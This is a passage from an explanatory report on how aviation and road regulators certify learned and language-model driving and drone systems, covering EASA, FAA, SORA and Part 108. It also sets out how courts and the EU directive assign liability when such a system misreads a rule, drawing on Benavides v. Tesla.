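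The bound assumes that the images are independent and come from the same conditions as later flights. If the 10,000 images are successive video frames from 50 flights, they may provide little more information than 50 independent images, for which the margin is 17 percentage points. In EASA's two-year MLEAP project, a consortium of Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis looked for concrete ways to meet such requirements.

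Learning assurance suits a landing-site detector because engineers can list types of ground and measure slopes. It is less suited to an inferred rule such as "do not fly over a crowd", because someone must decide how many people make a crowd before anyone can label the images. The model will learn that decision and any inconsistencies in it.

### The status of the European and American documents

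EASA's concept paper on machine learning gives detailed guidance on learning assurance. It covers Level 1 AI, which assists a person, and Level 2 AI, which works in a team with one, but not Level 3, advanced automation. A drone that reports to a supervisor might qualify as Level 2, but one that decides alone what the rules permit would belong to Level 3. The paper also includes measures to reduce the risk that remains when a developer cannot fully explain or assure a model.

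EASA began to turn this guidance into rules in November 2025. It describes the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that the proposal was open for comment for three months and also covers AI assistance and teaming between people and AI.

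EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 that would apply this general framework to each field of aviation, according to Aerospace Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. EASA lists drone manufacturers among those affected. In September 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the agency was still moving towards requirements for particular fields. Drone manufacturers can therefore work from the drafts, but EASA has not yet settled what the drafts will mean for their products.

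The industry standard that would be used alongside DO-178C is also unfinished. A joint committee of EUROCAE and the American engineering society SAE, formed in 2019, is writing it as ED-324 and ARP6983. It would guide the development and assurance of aircraft systems that contain machine learning. EUROCAE opened a draft for comment on 1 August 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025).

That month, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. But EUROCAE's annual report, released that June, still listed ED-324 as under development (EUROCAE, 2026). EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's list of documents, gives a target date of June 2027 for a separate analysis of reinforcement learning. Developers of driving models already use reinforcement learning, so if a drone developer borrowed their methods, the first edition might not cover all of the training.

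The FAA published its own plan, the *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, in 2024. The 31-page document states principles and intended work but does not create requirements. Its main distinction is between learned AI, which stays fixed in operation, and learning AI, which keeps adapting. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes the agency's concern that learning AI "may adapt in a manner that degrades performance".

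A frozen language model is learned AI in the FAA's terms, even if it reads a new airspace notice every morning. Approval would also have to cover the sources of text and how the model interprets that text, as with a car that retrieves its rules from a handbook.

According to Unmanned Airspace, the FAA planned to ask applicants to disclose their use of AI early, and it planned to take a direct part in these projects because they are new or unusual. This allows case-by-case approval, but there is still no general method. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US government research report released in June, describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify these applications with confidence.

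### A landing trial and a collision-avoidance network

Airbus tested a learned flight function on a large aircraft, the A350-1000, in its ATTOL project, which ended in 2020. With pilots on board, the aircraft taxied, took off and landed automatically, using cameras and image-recognition software to find the runway. Airbus made more than 500 flights, but about 450 of them only collected video for developing the software. It tested the automatic function on six flights, with five take-offs and landings on each.

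Thirty landings without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most one in ten. That is enough to demonstrate the technology, which was the project's purpose, but far from enough to certify it by testing alone. The video from the 450 flights could be used under learning assurance as evidence that the training data covered the runways, weather and light in which the function would operate.

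Researchers have mathematically proved more about AI that performs a smaller function. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, looks up its advice in a table that lists the best turn for each combination of distance, angle and speed. The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce it in less than 3 megabytes. In 2017, a group at Stanford University led by Guy Katz proved several properties of these networks, each of which has 300 artificial neurons.

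The group proved that, for a stated range of distances and speeds, the networks it checked would never advise that the way was clear when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching. Its method also found inputs for which some networks violated other requirements, showing engineers exactly where to correct them.

These networks were research prototypes, but they show that a learned function is easiest to certify when it has few inputs and only compresses an existing specification. Five numbers describe each encounter, and the original table specifies what the network should do. A drone that infers a rule from a notice or a signal has no such table to be checked against.

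### SORA, step by step

Most drones avoid this level of scrutiny because they are small and the authority restricts where they fly. For medium-risk operations, European authorities use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method from JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. Version 2.5, which JARUS published in 2024, has ten steps.

Suppose an operator wants to use a drone to carry blood samples from a clinic to a laboratory, and the drone will fly out of the pilot's sight. It is 2 m across and flies below 120 m at up to 30 m/s. The route crosses a suburb with 3,000 people per square kilometre.

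The operator first describes the flight, the drone and the crew. The second step gives a ground risk class, here 6, based on the drone's size and speed and the number of people below. In the third step, the operator can lower the class with safeguards. A tested parachute lowers it by one point, and so does evidence that most people below are indoors, which leaves 4.

Steps four and five classify air risk, the chance of meeting a crewed aircraft. The classes run from a, where such meetings are very unlikely, to d, near busy airports. Uncontrolled airspace at low height over a town is class c. The operator could argue for a lower class with evidence that few aircraft use this route. In step six, SORA sets how well the drone must detect and avoid the aircraft it might still meet. For class c, this must cut the risk of collision to about a third of what it would otherwise be.

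The seventh step combines the ground and air classes into a specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL) from I to VI. A final ground class of 4 and an air class of c give level IV. The table compares this flight with a flight by the same drone over farmland, where the operator claims no credit for shelter because people work outdoors.

| | Suburb | Farmland |
|---|---|---|
| People per square kilometre | 3,000 | 20 |
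| Initial ground risk class | 6 | 4 |
| Class after safeguards | 4 | 3 |
| Air risk class | c | b |
| SAIL | IV | II |
| Target for loss of control | 1 in 10,000 flight hours | 1 in 100 flight hours |

Step eight determines how reliably the drone must stay within its planned airspace, depending on what lies next to that airspace. A stadium beside the route would require stronger containment. In step nine, SORA lists safety objectives for the design, crew, maintenance and procedures, and the SAIL determines how much proof each one needs. At a low SAIL, the operator can often declare that it meets an objective, while at a high SAIL an independent body has to check. In step ten, the operator collects the evidence for the authority.

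The drone and its software are identical in both columns, but its target is a hundred times stricter over the suburb. An approval under SORA therefore certifies an operation more than a design. Design matters more as the level rises. In the European Union, EASA itself verifies parts of the design at level IV, and levels V and VI require a type certificate, as for a crewed aircraft.

This is a sensible way to handle a model that nobody can fully explain, because the authority can limit the harm from any error. But the SAIL depends on who is below and nearby, and doesn't change if a language model replaces the pilot in deciding which rules apply. If police close part of the suburb's airspace for an hour and the drone misreads the notice, it can break the law while flying steadily along its approved route, inside its planned airspace, with no loss of control in the ordinary sense.

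### The proposed Part 108

American operators have so far needed waivers or exemptions for most flights beyond the pilot's sight. Commercial UAV News quotes an industry group as saying that many of these approvals involved "very limited or no assessment" of whether the aircraft was airworthy. Like SORA at its lower levels, the approvals depended mainly on how the operator flew.

The FAA's proposed Part 108 would replace case-by-case permission with general rules. The agency's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes flights at or below 400 ft by drones weighing up to 1,320 lb, including cargo. Manufacturers would test these drones against FAA-accepted industry standards instead of obtaining traditional airworthiness certificates. *The Fine Print of Part 108*, from the trade site Autonomy Global, and comments from the business-aviation association NBAA (2025) identify some of the main clauses.

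| Clause | Subject | Proposed requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 108.165 | Operating area | The FAA approves each area where an operator wants to fly |
| 108.185 | People below | Limits become stricter across five categories of population density |
| 108.195 | Right of way | The drone gives way to crewed aircraft in four situations |
| 108.310 | Flight coordinator | The operator names one before each flight if the manufacturer's instructions require it |
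| 108.715 | Declaration of compliance | The manufacturer declares that the design meets accepted standards |

NBAA objects that some of these industry standards don't exist yet. ED-324, the standard for learned software, is one example because it is unfinished. NBAA also criticises the population categories because they account for how severe an accident would be but not how likely it is, and give no credit for people being indoors. SORA does give that credit, as the suburban example shows.

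The FAA published the proposed rule on 7 August 2025, and it was not yet final in early December 2026. DLA Piper (2025), in *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework*, calculated a deadline of 2 April 2026 from an executive order. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on 3 December that the White House had been reviewing the final text since 10 July, and that a separate deadline set by Congress fell on 7 December. The clauses described here come from the proposal, and the final rule may change them.

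### Who gives way

The right-of-way clause drew the most attention. In January 2026, the FAA reopened the proposal for comments on this subject, in FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), after more than half of about 3,100 earlier comments had discussed it. As proposed, the drone gives way if at least one of these conditions holds:

- the crewed aircraft is broadcasting its position by ADS-B, the standard radio system, or an approved alternative
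- the encounter is in Class B or C airspace, around busier airports
- the crewed aircraft is taking off or landing at an airport or heliport
- the area below is in Category 5, the most densely populated

Otherwise the crewed aircraft must give way to the drone. An engineer can write this rule as a formula far more easily than the one about a road worker's wave. A map supplies two of the conditions and a radio receiver supplies a third. Only the take-off and landing condition may require the drone to judge what a pilot intends, for example when a small aeroplane descends near an airstrip.

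A precise rule can still fail if the pilot and the drone have different information. Suppose an aeroplane's transmitter stops working without the pilot noticing. The pilot expects the drone to give way, but the drone receives no signal and keeps its course. The FAA appears to have had this problem in mind when it asked whether tracking devices should warn the pilot when they fail.

The drone may also be unable to detect the aeroplane by other means, because the proposal requires drones to detect non-broadcasting aircraft only in Class B and C airspace and over Category 5 areas. Elsewhere, a drone could have right of way over an aircraft it cannot detect, and safety would depend on whether the other pilot spots a small drone in time. The FAA reports that many commenters saw practical problems in asking crewed aircraft to yield.

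The proposed incident reports have a gap similar to the one in California's new reports for cars. Operators would report a malfunction that leads to a flight into an unauthorised area, but misreading a boundary may not count as a malfunction.

### Drones that read instructions and notices

Under Part 108, the operator would have to know the airspace restrictions along the route, including any in Notices to Airmen (NOTAMs), which announce temporary changes such as closed airspace. A company with hundreds of daily flights has good reason to use a language model to read these restrictions. DLA Piper (2025) explains that flight coordinators would give high-level commands through automated systems instead of steering the drone, and a language model could interpret those commands too.

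In 2023, a Microsoft team gave ChatGPT a list of functions for a real drone, such as taking off and flying to a position. The model wrote programs that used these functions to carry out requests typed in ordinary English. It asked questions when a request was ambiguous and planned a zigzag path to inspect shelves. The team had a person check the results and advised against giving such a model full control of a robot where safety is critical.

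Today's models are far more capable, but a demonstration like this doesn't provide a failure rate, and this one didn't involve airspace law. There is no public record of any authority certifying a drone that uses a language model to decide which airspace rules apply to it. EASA's drafts cover only assistance and human-AI teaming, and the FAA has not accepted a standard that a manufacturer could use to declare such a function compliant.

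A notice might close the airspace within two miles of a wildfire, from the ground to 2,500 ft, until 18:00, "except aircraft supporting the firefighting effort". Ordinary software can apply the radius, altitude and time limits, but the exception needs interpretation. A drone carrying medicine to an injured firefighter might qualify, while one carrying lunch to a fire station probably wouldn't.

Unlike in the roadworks case, the operator can convert the model's reading into a written rule before take-off. The model would propose a boundary and quote the sentence it relied on, a person would check both, and a simple geofence would enforce the approved boundary in flight. This separates the uncertain step of interpretation from the flying and leaves a record of it. Wrongly applying a closure also does little harm, because the drone stays on the ground.

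The human check still has to work across many flights. Suppose one flight in 200 is subject to a notice with an exception, and the model misreads one in 100 of these notices. An operator with 500 flights a day would have a misreading about every 40 days. If the person checking catches nine in ten, one would get through about every 400 days. The checker may catch a smaller share as errors become rare, as can happen with drivers who supervise a car.

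The World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026) argues that regulators must also define how much authority automated systems have in flight. One workable limit for notices would let the model add restrictions by itself but require a person to approve any exception before the model relied on it.

### Exposure and flying hours compared with cars

An aviation authority has more control over exposure than a road authority. Moving the blood-sample route from the suburb to farmland cuts the number of people below by a factor of 150, and a height limit keeps the drone away from most other aircraft. A city taxi cannot avoid people because they are on the streets where it works.

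Aviation also has a smaller and more standardised set of signals than road traffic, where a road worker's wave has no official form in many places. A fighter aircraft rocks its wings in front of another aircraft to order it to follow, and a steady red light from a control tower means that an aircraft in flight must give way and keep circling. International rules define these signals, so engineers can specify the correct response to each one, although a camera still has to recognise it.

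Drones, however, have far fewer operating hours to learn from. To support the suburban route's target of one loss of control in 10,000 hours, the operator would need 30,000 hours without a loss of control. Twenty drones, each flying four hours a day, would take just over a year to reach that total. Waymo's fleet drives that many hours in about two days, assuming an average speed of 20 mph. By the time of the FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* (2026), the agency had certificated only seven drone operators under Part 135, its rules for air carriers. As with cars, a software update could restart much of the count of hours.

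Flight records partly make up for this shortage in judging whether a drone obeys the rules. Part 108 would require operators to keep a record of the path, height, date and time of every flight. An authority could compare these records with the published closures and count how often drones encountered a closed area and how often they entered it. Nobody has published the equivalent figure for cars, even for encounters with stopped school buses. Software could do most of the comparison, and a person would need to judge only the flights for which the operator claimed an exception.

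## Who is liable when an inferred rule is wrong

When a violation injures someone, an insurer or a court has to decide who should pay, which an authority can leave undecided when it counts a fleet's violations. Suppose a worker without a flag gives a courtesy wave at the roadworks, and the car takes it as permission to pass the red light. The car hits a cyclist crossing on green and breaks her leg. The cameras had detected the worker, the brakes worked, and the car was running the approved software.

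### Five possible defendants

If the car has a supervised system, like the Teslas approved in the Netherlands, the cyclist can claim against the driver. If it is a driverless taxi, the cyclist can claim against the operator instead. Either way, other companies and the city may also be responsible.

| Defendant | Possible claim | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Supervising driver | Failed to brake | The car moved off too suddenly |
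| Taxi operator | Its remote assistant approved the manoeuvre | The car never asked for help |
| Car manufacturer | Sold a car that obeys people without authority | The car met every approval requirement |
| Supplier of the driving model | The model misjudged the wave | The manufacturer decided how to use the model |
| Road authority or its contractor | The worker waved traffic into a junction | A careful driver would have checked for cyclists |

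The claim over the worker's wave is ordinary and does not depend on how the car works. A claim that the city should have put up a clearer sign may be harder to win. In *Gorringe v Calderdale* (2004), Britain's highest court held that a highway authority's duty to maintain a road did not include painting a warning on it.

The claim against the driver rests on negligence. *A Practical Guide to the Law of Driverless Cars* (Glassbrook, Northey and Milligan, 2019) explains that a claimant in England must prove that the driver owed a duty of care, which is rarely disputed, and that the driver breached that duty and so caused the injury. The court compares the driver's conduct with that of a reasonable driver, so it does not need to know what the driver was thinking.

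A negligence claim against the manufacturer concerns what its engineers did, perhaps a year before the crash, because a car is not a person and cannot be negligent in law. The cyclist would have to show that the engineers should have tested the car's response to courtesy waves, or that they knew of the problem and released the software anyway.

Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but in a product liability claim the claimant still has to prove that the product was defective. Some traffic laws go further and make the keeper of a car pay for injuries that its operation causes, even if nothing was wrong with the car.

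American courts recognise three kinds of product defect: manufacturing defects, design defects and missing warnings. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a cracked brake disc. The car in the cyclist's case has no such defect, because every copy of a frozen model has the same parameters. A missing warning is also a poor basis for her claim, since a cyclist does not read the car's manual. She therefore has to argue that the design was defective.

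### A safer alternative to a rule nobody wrote

Many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm at an acceptable cost. If engineers had written the car's rules, the cyclist's expert could propose adding "with a red flag" to the line that lets a worker override a red light. The court could then judge the cost and effect of that change.

A learned model has no such line. The expert could propose retraining it with more examples of courtesy waves, but would have to show that the new model would have waited at this junction and drives no worse elsewhere. Showing this would require the manufacturer's data and computers. But the manufacturer could still reply that a model trained in 2027 is weak evidence of what was possible in 2026. Skadden's *Manufacturers Won't Bear All Liability For Driverless* (2019) points out that many states generally impose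 no liability if the manufacturer took reasonable care and the product matched the state of the art.

The expert has a better chance by proposing a change to the system around the model, such as a monitor that holds the car at a red light until a remote operator releases it. At the rates assumed earlier, the car meets 2,000 courtesy waves at red lights per million km, wrongly obeys 20 of them and creates one hazard. If one hazard in ten injures somebody, at an average cost of €200,000, these errors cost:

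1 × 1/10 × €200,000 = €20,000 per million km

Over that distance, the car would also meet 200 workers with authority. If it asked an operator for release at each of these encounters and at the 20 courtesy waves, the monitor would cost €1,100 at €5 per request. An operator who wrongly approved one courtesy wave in ten would still prevent €18,000 of harm. The comparison leaves out delays to traffic, but a jury could follow it without knowing the model's parameters.

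Some states instead ask whether a product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. This test favours the cyclist, because most people expect a car to wait at a red light when somebody is crossing. Courts may also presume a defect in some cases. *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On* (Rabb, 2026) reports that a Florida appeals court preserved such a presumption in August 2026 when it upheld a $103 million award against Ford. That case concerned a modified Mustang that exploded, and an explosion is much easier to recognise as a failure than a misread wave.

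### *Benavides v. Tesla*

A Florida case shows how claimants can win without explaining a driving system's decisions. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, an earlier driver assistance system, in Key Largo. He dropped his phone and was looking for it on the floor when the car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

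Tesla blamed the driver, but the court largely rejected that argument and let the main design-defect claims go to a jury, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. The claimants argued that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to the roads it was designed for and done more to keep drivers attentive. Both alternatives were simple to describe, and neither required anyone to work out why the software had failed to stop at the sign.

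In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) infers that the jury accepted the design arguments. McGee had already settled with the claimants and was not a defendant. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* gives the sums that Tesla was ordered to pay:

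| Award | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation to Benavides's estate | $19.5 million |
| Compensation to Angulo | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages, shared between them | $200 million |

The compensation is Tesla's 33% share of about $129 million in total losses. Tesla had reportedly rejected a $60 million settlement offer.

The victims were bystanders, which mattered because in most states a driver who was 67% at fault would have recovered nothing. Most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers themselves. The cyclist injured at the roadworks is a bystander like Benavides, so she could still recover from the manufacturer even if a jury put most of the blame on the supervising driver.

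In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla also pointed to a pre-trial agreement that it says limits punitive damages to three times compensatory damages (Electrek, *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash*, 2026). If the limit applies to the $42.6 million, the punitive award would fall to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million.

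Tesla's appeal is pending before the federal appeals court for Florida, Alabama and Georgia. The attorneys general of those three states have asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least make the same reduction, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) summarises a broader argument from a coalition of business groups, that the verdict would oblige carmakers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. If the appeals court agrees, the cyclist's expert could struggle to argue for a red-light monitor that no competitor uses.

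Few other cases have produced rulings on design. *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Tesla settled a suit over a fatal collision with a parked fire engine in September 2026, shortly before a jury trial, and had settled another fatal case in June. Confidential settlements compensate the victims but give other courts no finding to follow.

### How people divide blame

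Experiments suggest that the jury's division of blame in *Benavides* was not unusual. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues asked people about hypothetical crashes in which two drivers sharing control of a car, each either a human or a machine, killed a pedestrian. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the human.

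*Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation* (Liu and Du, 2022) found a bias in the other direction. Its participants judged a crash caused by automation more harshly than a similar crash caused by a human, and thought the victim deserved more compensation. Both results can be right, because Awad and colleagues found reduced blame for the automation only when the human had also erred.

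If the findings of these studies carry over to court, the manufacturer of a supervised car that misreads a person's wave would pay less than its share, because the driver also failed to brake. The maker of a driverless taxi would have no driver to share the blame with. But participants in these studies read short scenarios, while jurors hear experts and lawyers for days and receive instructions on the law.

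### The computer driver

William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in automated vehicle safety, want courts to judge the car's driving directly. They propose that the law treat the automated driving system as a "computer driver" that owes other road users a duty of care, with the manufacturer liable for any breach. Their paper *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles* defines the computer driver as negligent if it takes less care than is expected of an attentive and unimpaired human driver in similar circumstances.

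This avoids the problem of the missing rule. A court would ask whether an attentive person would have driven into the cyclist's path after a courtesy wave. If not, the cyclist wins, and nobody has to find the rule in the model or design a better one. Koopman (2023), in *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts*, argues that negligence suits everyday mishaps and that product liability should keep its usual role. The difference in cost could decide whether people claim at all, because few lawyers would hire a machine learning expert to recover €4,000 for a damaged bicycle.

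The proposal also has a constitutional purpose. In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicle equipment and the states regulate drivers. Widen and Koopman (2023) argue in *Winning the Imitation Game* that replacing the human driver with equipment could move responsibility for liability from the states to the federal government, and that the legal fiction of a computer driver prevents this.

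Supervised cars need further rules because control passes between person and machine. Widen and Koopman, in *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, define four modes: testing, autonomous, supervisory and conventional. Their rules specify who is mainly responsible at each moment of a handover, and protect the driver from being found negligent during part of it. If that protection lasted ten seconds, for example, and the car hit a cyclist three seconds after prompting the driver to take over, the manufacturer could not blame the driver for reacting slowly.

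Comparing a system with a human driver works less well when careful people disagree. Some attentive drivers would follow a courtesy wave through an apparently empty junction and others would not, so two juries could reach opposite verdicts on the same manoeuvre. An engineer who wanted to comply would have no fixed rule to follow. Widen and Koopman could fairly answer that human drivers already face this uncertainty, and that juries have held them to the standard for a century.

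Another objection is that the human standard could discourage manufacturers from deploying safer vehicles. A fleet might cause 80% fewer injuries than human drivers and still make a few mistakes that no attentive person would make, and its manufacturer would pay for each one. This objection does not seem decisive, because a fleet that causes 80% fewer injuries should also face far fewer claims. The human standard may also be too lenient. It would excuse a manufacturer whose car hit a cyclist that the car's cameras could have detected but no human driver could have seen.

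### Liability tied to test results

In *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, argues that a manufacturer should generally not be liable for a crash in which the driving system worked as designed, if it tested the system adequately before sale and told buyers about the remaining risk. One system controls a whole fleet, so its performance across the fleet measures the risk of each car. Insurance on the vehicle would cover the victim, and buyers could judge the car's risk from the premium.

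Manufacturers would know their obligations before they sold anything, and courts would not have to re-examine the system's design after every crash. They could also rely on the kind of evidence authorities already collect, such as crash rates and scenario results.

A liability standard based on a fleet's overall performance is weak for inferred rules because a good average can excuse a specific error. If a Waymo car had injured a child while passing a stopped school bus, for example, the fleet's low crash rate could have protected the manufacturer from liability. The manufacturer would also need new evidence after each software update to keep that protection.

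In a paper on acceptable safety, Koopman and Widen argue that lower overall risk than human drivers is not enough. They want automated vehicles to meet other criteria too, including no transfer of risk onto vulnerable people and no negligent driving. It seems workable to use test results to decide whether a fleet may operate and whether its maker deserves punitive damages, and a negligence standard to decide whether an injured cyclist receives compensation.

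### The EU's new product liability law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 product liability law and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It originally applied to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this to after 8 December, so a car first sold on 9 December is covered. Cars sold earlier stay under the old law, though a substantial modification by software update may bring them under the new one.

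Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that Germany's parliament passed its law in October. Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The cyclist therefore does not have to propose an alternative design. She still has to prove the defect, her injury and the link between them. In certain circumstances, though, courts must presume a defect, and the manufacturer can rebut that presumption.

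| When a court presumes a defect | At the roadworks |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence | The manufacturer withholds the car's recordings |
| The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent such harm | The car had to comply with traffic law and passed a red light |
| An obvious malfunction caused the damage | Doubtful, because every part worked |
| Proof is excessively difficult and a defect is likely | The cyclist cannot explain why the model obeyed the wave |

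The second presumption could be powerful once Regulation No. 185 applies, because that regulation requires automated vehicles to comply with traffic rules. But manufacturers could argue that the requirement allows a low rate of violations and that running one red light does not breach it. This argument would be easier to make for a supervised car, because Regulation No. 171 only requires the system to be designed to follow traffic rules.

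The last presumption fits learned models best. The directive's introduction cites machine learning as a source of technical complexity and says that a claimant need not explain an AI system's characteristics to show that proof is too difficult. The cyclist would only have to show that a defect was likely. A recording of the car entering the junction on red, with her in plain view, might be enough.

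Under another provision, courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale. The introduction also says that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. That passage mainly concerns products that change after sale. A frozen model does not change, but it can still respond to a new gesture in a way its makers did not expect, so a court could apply the same reasoning.

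Under the directive, a manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after sale, but not if the defect comes from software, an update or a connected digital service under its control. The directive gives a continuous supply of traffic data as an example of such a service, and a driving code that the car retrieves from the manufacturer's server could be another. The city that wrote the code is in a different position, because the directive does not count information as a product.

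The worker's wave does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the cyclist either. If a defect and another person's act together cause an injury, the manufacturer remains fully liable to the victim. If the model was defective, the cyclist can also claim the full amount from its supplier, leaving the two companies to divide the cost between them. Her own carelessness could reduce the award.

The introduction to the directive says that a court should be able to find a product defective because another from the same production series has already been proved defective. Cars with the same frozen model resemble a production series more closely than most goods do, so one judgment on courtesy waves could help claimants in cases involving any car that runs the same version.

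The directive covers injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. If the car waits at the red light and delays an ambulance, the ambulance service cannot recover its extra costs under these rules.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, but withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have helped people who sue over a person's or company's fault by letting courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and presume a causal link in some cases. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that socialist and green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while a leading centre-right member said the AI Act was enough. The lack of such rules for fault claims matters most when someone sues a taxi operator, whose remote assistant may have been careless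 even if the car had no defect.

### Who pays first in Germany and Britain

Under German law, the cyclist can receive compensation without a court deciding whether the model was defective. Under section 7 of the Road Traffic Act, the keeper of a vehicle is liable when its operation injures someone, except in cases of force majeure, and compulsory insurance covers the claim. If an automated driving function caused the harm, the Act limits compensation for deaths and injuries to €10 million per event, twice the ordinary limit. A human driver is also liable unless they can show that they were not at fault.

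Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then claim from whoever was responsible. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for the way an authorised vehicle drives itself, and makes an approved company answerable to the regulator for the vehicle's driving. Most of this will take effect only when the government implements the 2024 Act, which it plans to do in 2027.

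Criminal law is harder to adapt because it usually punishes a person's fault. *Negligence Failures and Negligence Fixes* (Giannini and Kwik, 2023) compares the models that Singapore, France and the United Kingdom developed for this problem, and traces the difficulty to the characteristics of modern AI.

An insurer can pay the cyclist before the dispute over the inferred rule is settled. It may then sue the manufacturer, and the EU directive lets it do so in her place. An insurer with thousands of policies can afford experts and may notice that several claims involve the same gesture. But if it decides that each claim is too small to pursue, the manufacturer pays nothing for the error and has less reason to correct it.

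### California's notices of noncompliance

California has separated traffic enforcement from compensation. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a driverless car after an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket because the car had no driver. Since 1 July 2026, officers who observe an alleged violation can issue a notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance. Inside Global Tech reports that the manufacturer must respond within 72 hours.

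An injured cyclist's lawyer could use earlier notices to show that the company knew its cars misread gestures. The notices themselves provide no compensation, but companies also have to prove that they can pay damages, through insurance, their own funds or a bond.

In *Driverless cars can now get citations* (Rodriguez, 2026), Koopman doubts that a fine of several hundred dollars would matter to a large company, and says the effect depends on what happens with the information. The notices will be most useful if the Department of Motor Vehicles groups them by cause. For example, grouping could show that ten seemingly unrelated red-light violations at different junctions all happened while a pedestrian was waving.

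The same rules let local officials close an area in an emergency by sending manufacturers an electronic message. Each manufacturer must direct its cars to leave and avoid the area within two minutes. A written instruction with a time and a boundary replaces an inference from tape, gestures and parked fire engines. If a car then drives into the area, a court can compare the car's position with the message.

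### Whether approval protects the manufacturer

The manufacturer will probably argue that an authority examined the car and approved it. Under the EU directive, a manufacturer escapes liability if compliance with legal requirements caused the defect. This defence would apply if the law required cars to obey anyone in a high-visibility jacket and the car did so. It does not apply if the approval permitted the design without requiring it.

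The manufacturer can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available, whatever the company itself knew. This defence should fail in the roadworks case, because testers can stage a courtesy wave in an afternoon. It would be stronger for an error that depended on a rare combination of features nobody had reason to test.

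American law is mostly similar. Under the federal vehicle safety statute, complying with a safety standard does not exempt anyone from common-law liability. But in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court held that a federal standard blocked a claim that a car should have had an airbag, because the standard deliberately gave carmakers a choice of safety devices. NHTSA's planned behavioural tests could raise the same question if a standard let manufacturers choose how a car responds to hand signals. For aircraft, a federal appeals court held in *Sikkelee v. Precision Airmotive* (2016) that the FAA's approval of a design did not by itself bar a state-law claim.

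Approval documents can also hurt the manufacturer. If the manufacturer accepted one wrong response in 100 courtesy waves in its safety case, the cyclist's lawyer could present that as proof that the company knew cars would run red lights. The company's lawyers could then press engineers to leave such numbers out, which would make the safety case less useful to the authority. Courts could reduce this pressure by treating a candid estimate as evidence of care when they consider punitive damages. Similarly, under the EU directive, neither a recall nor a better update proves by itself that the earlier product was defective.

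### Reconstructing the rule from recorded data

Records can usually show who was controlling a car. After a Tesla crashed into a house in Texas and killed a woman, the National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by fully pressing the accelerator (Law360, *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*). German law requires cars with automated functions to record when and where control passes between driver and system. Such data would show that the system was driving at the roadworks, but not why it moved off.

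A log might also record that the car detected a red light, a worker and an arm movement. If the model also generated the sentence "proceed because the worker is directing traffic", the cyclist's lawyer could use it as evidence of the rule the car followed. It would be weak evidence on its own, because in the experiments on Alpamayo-1.5 such sentences had only a limited influence on the path.

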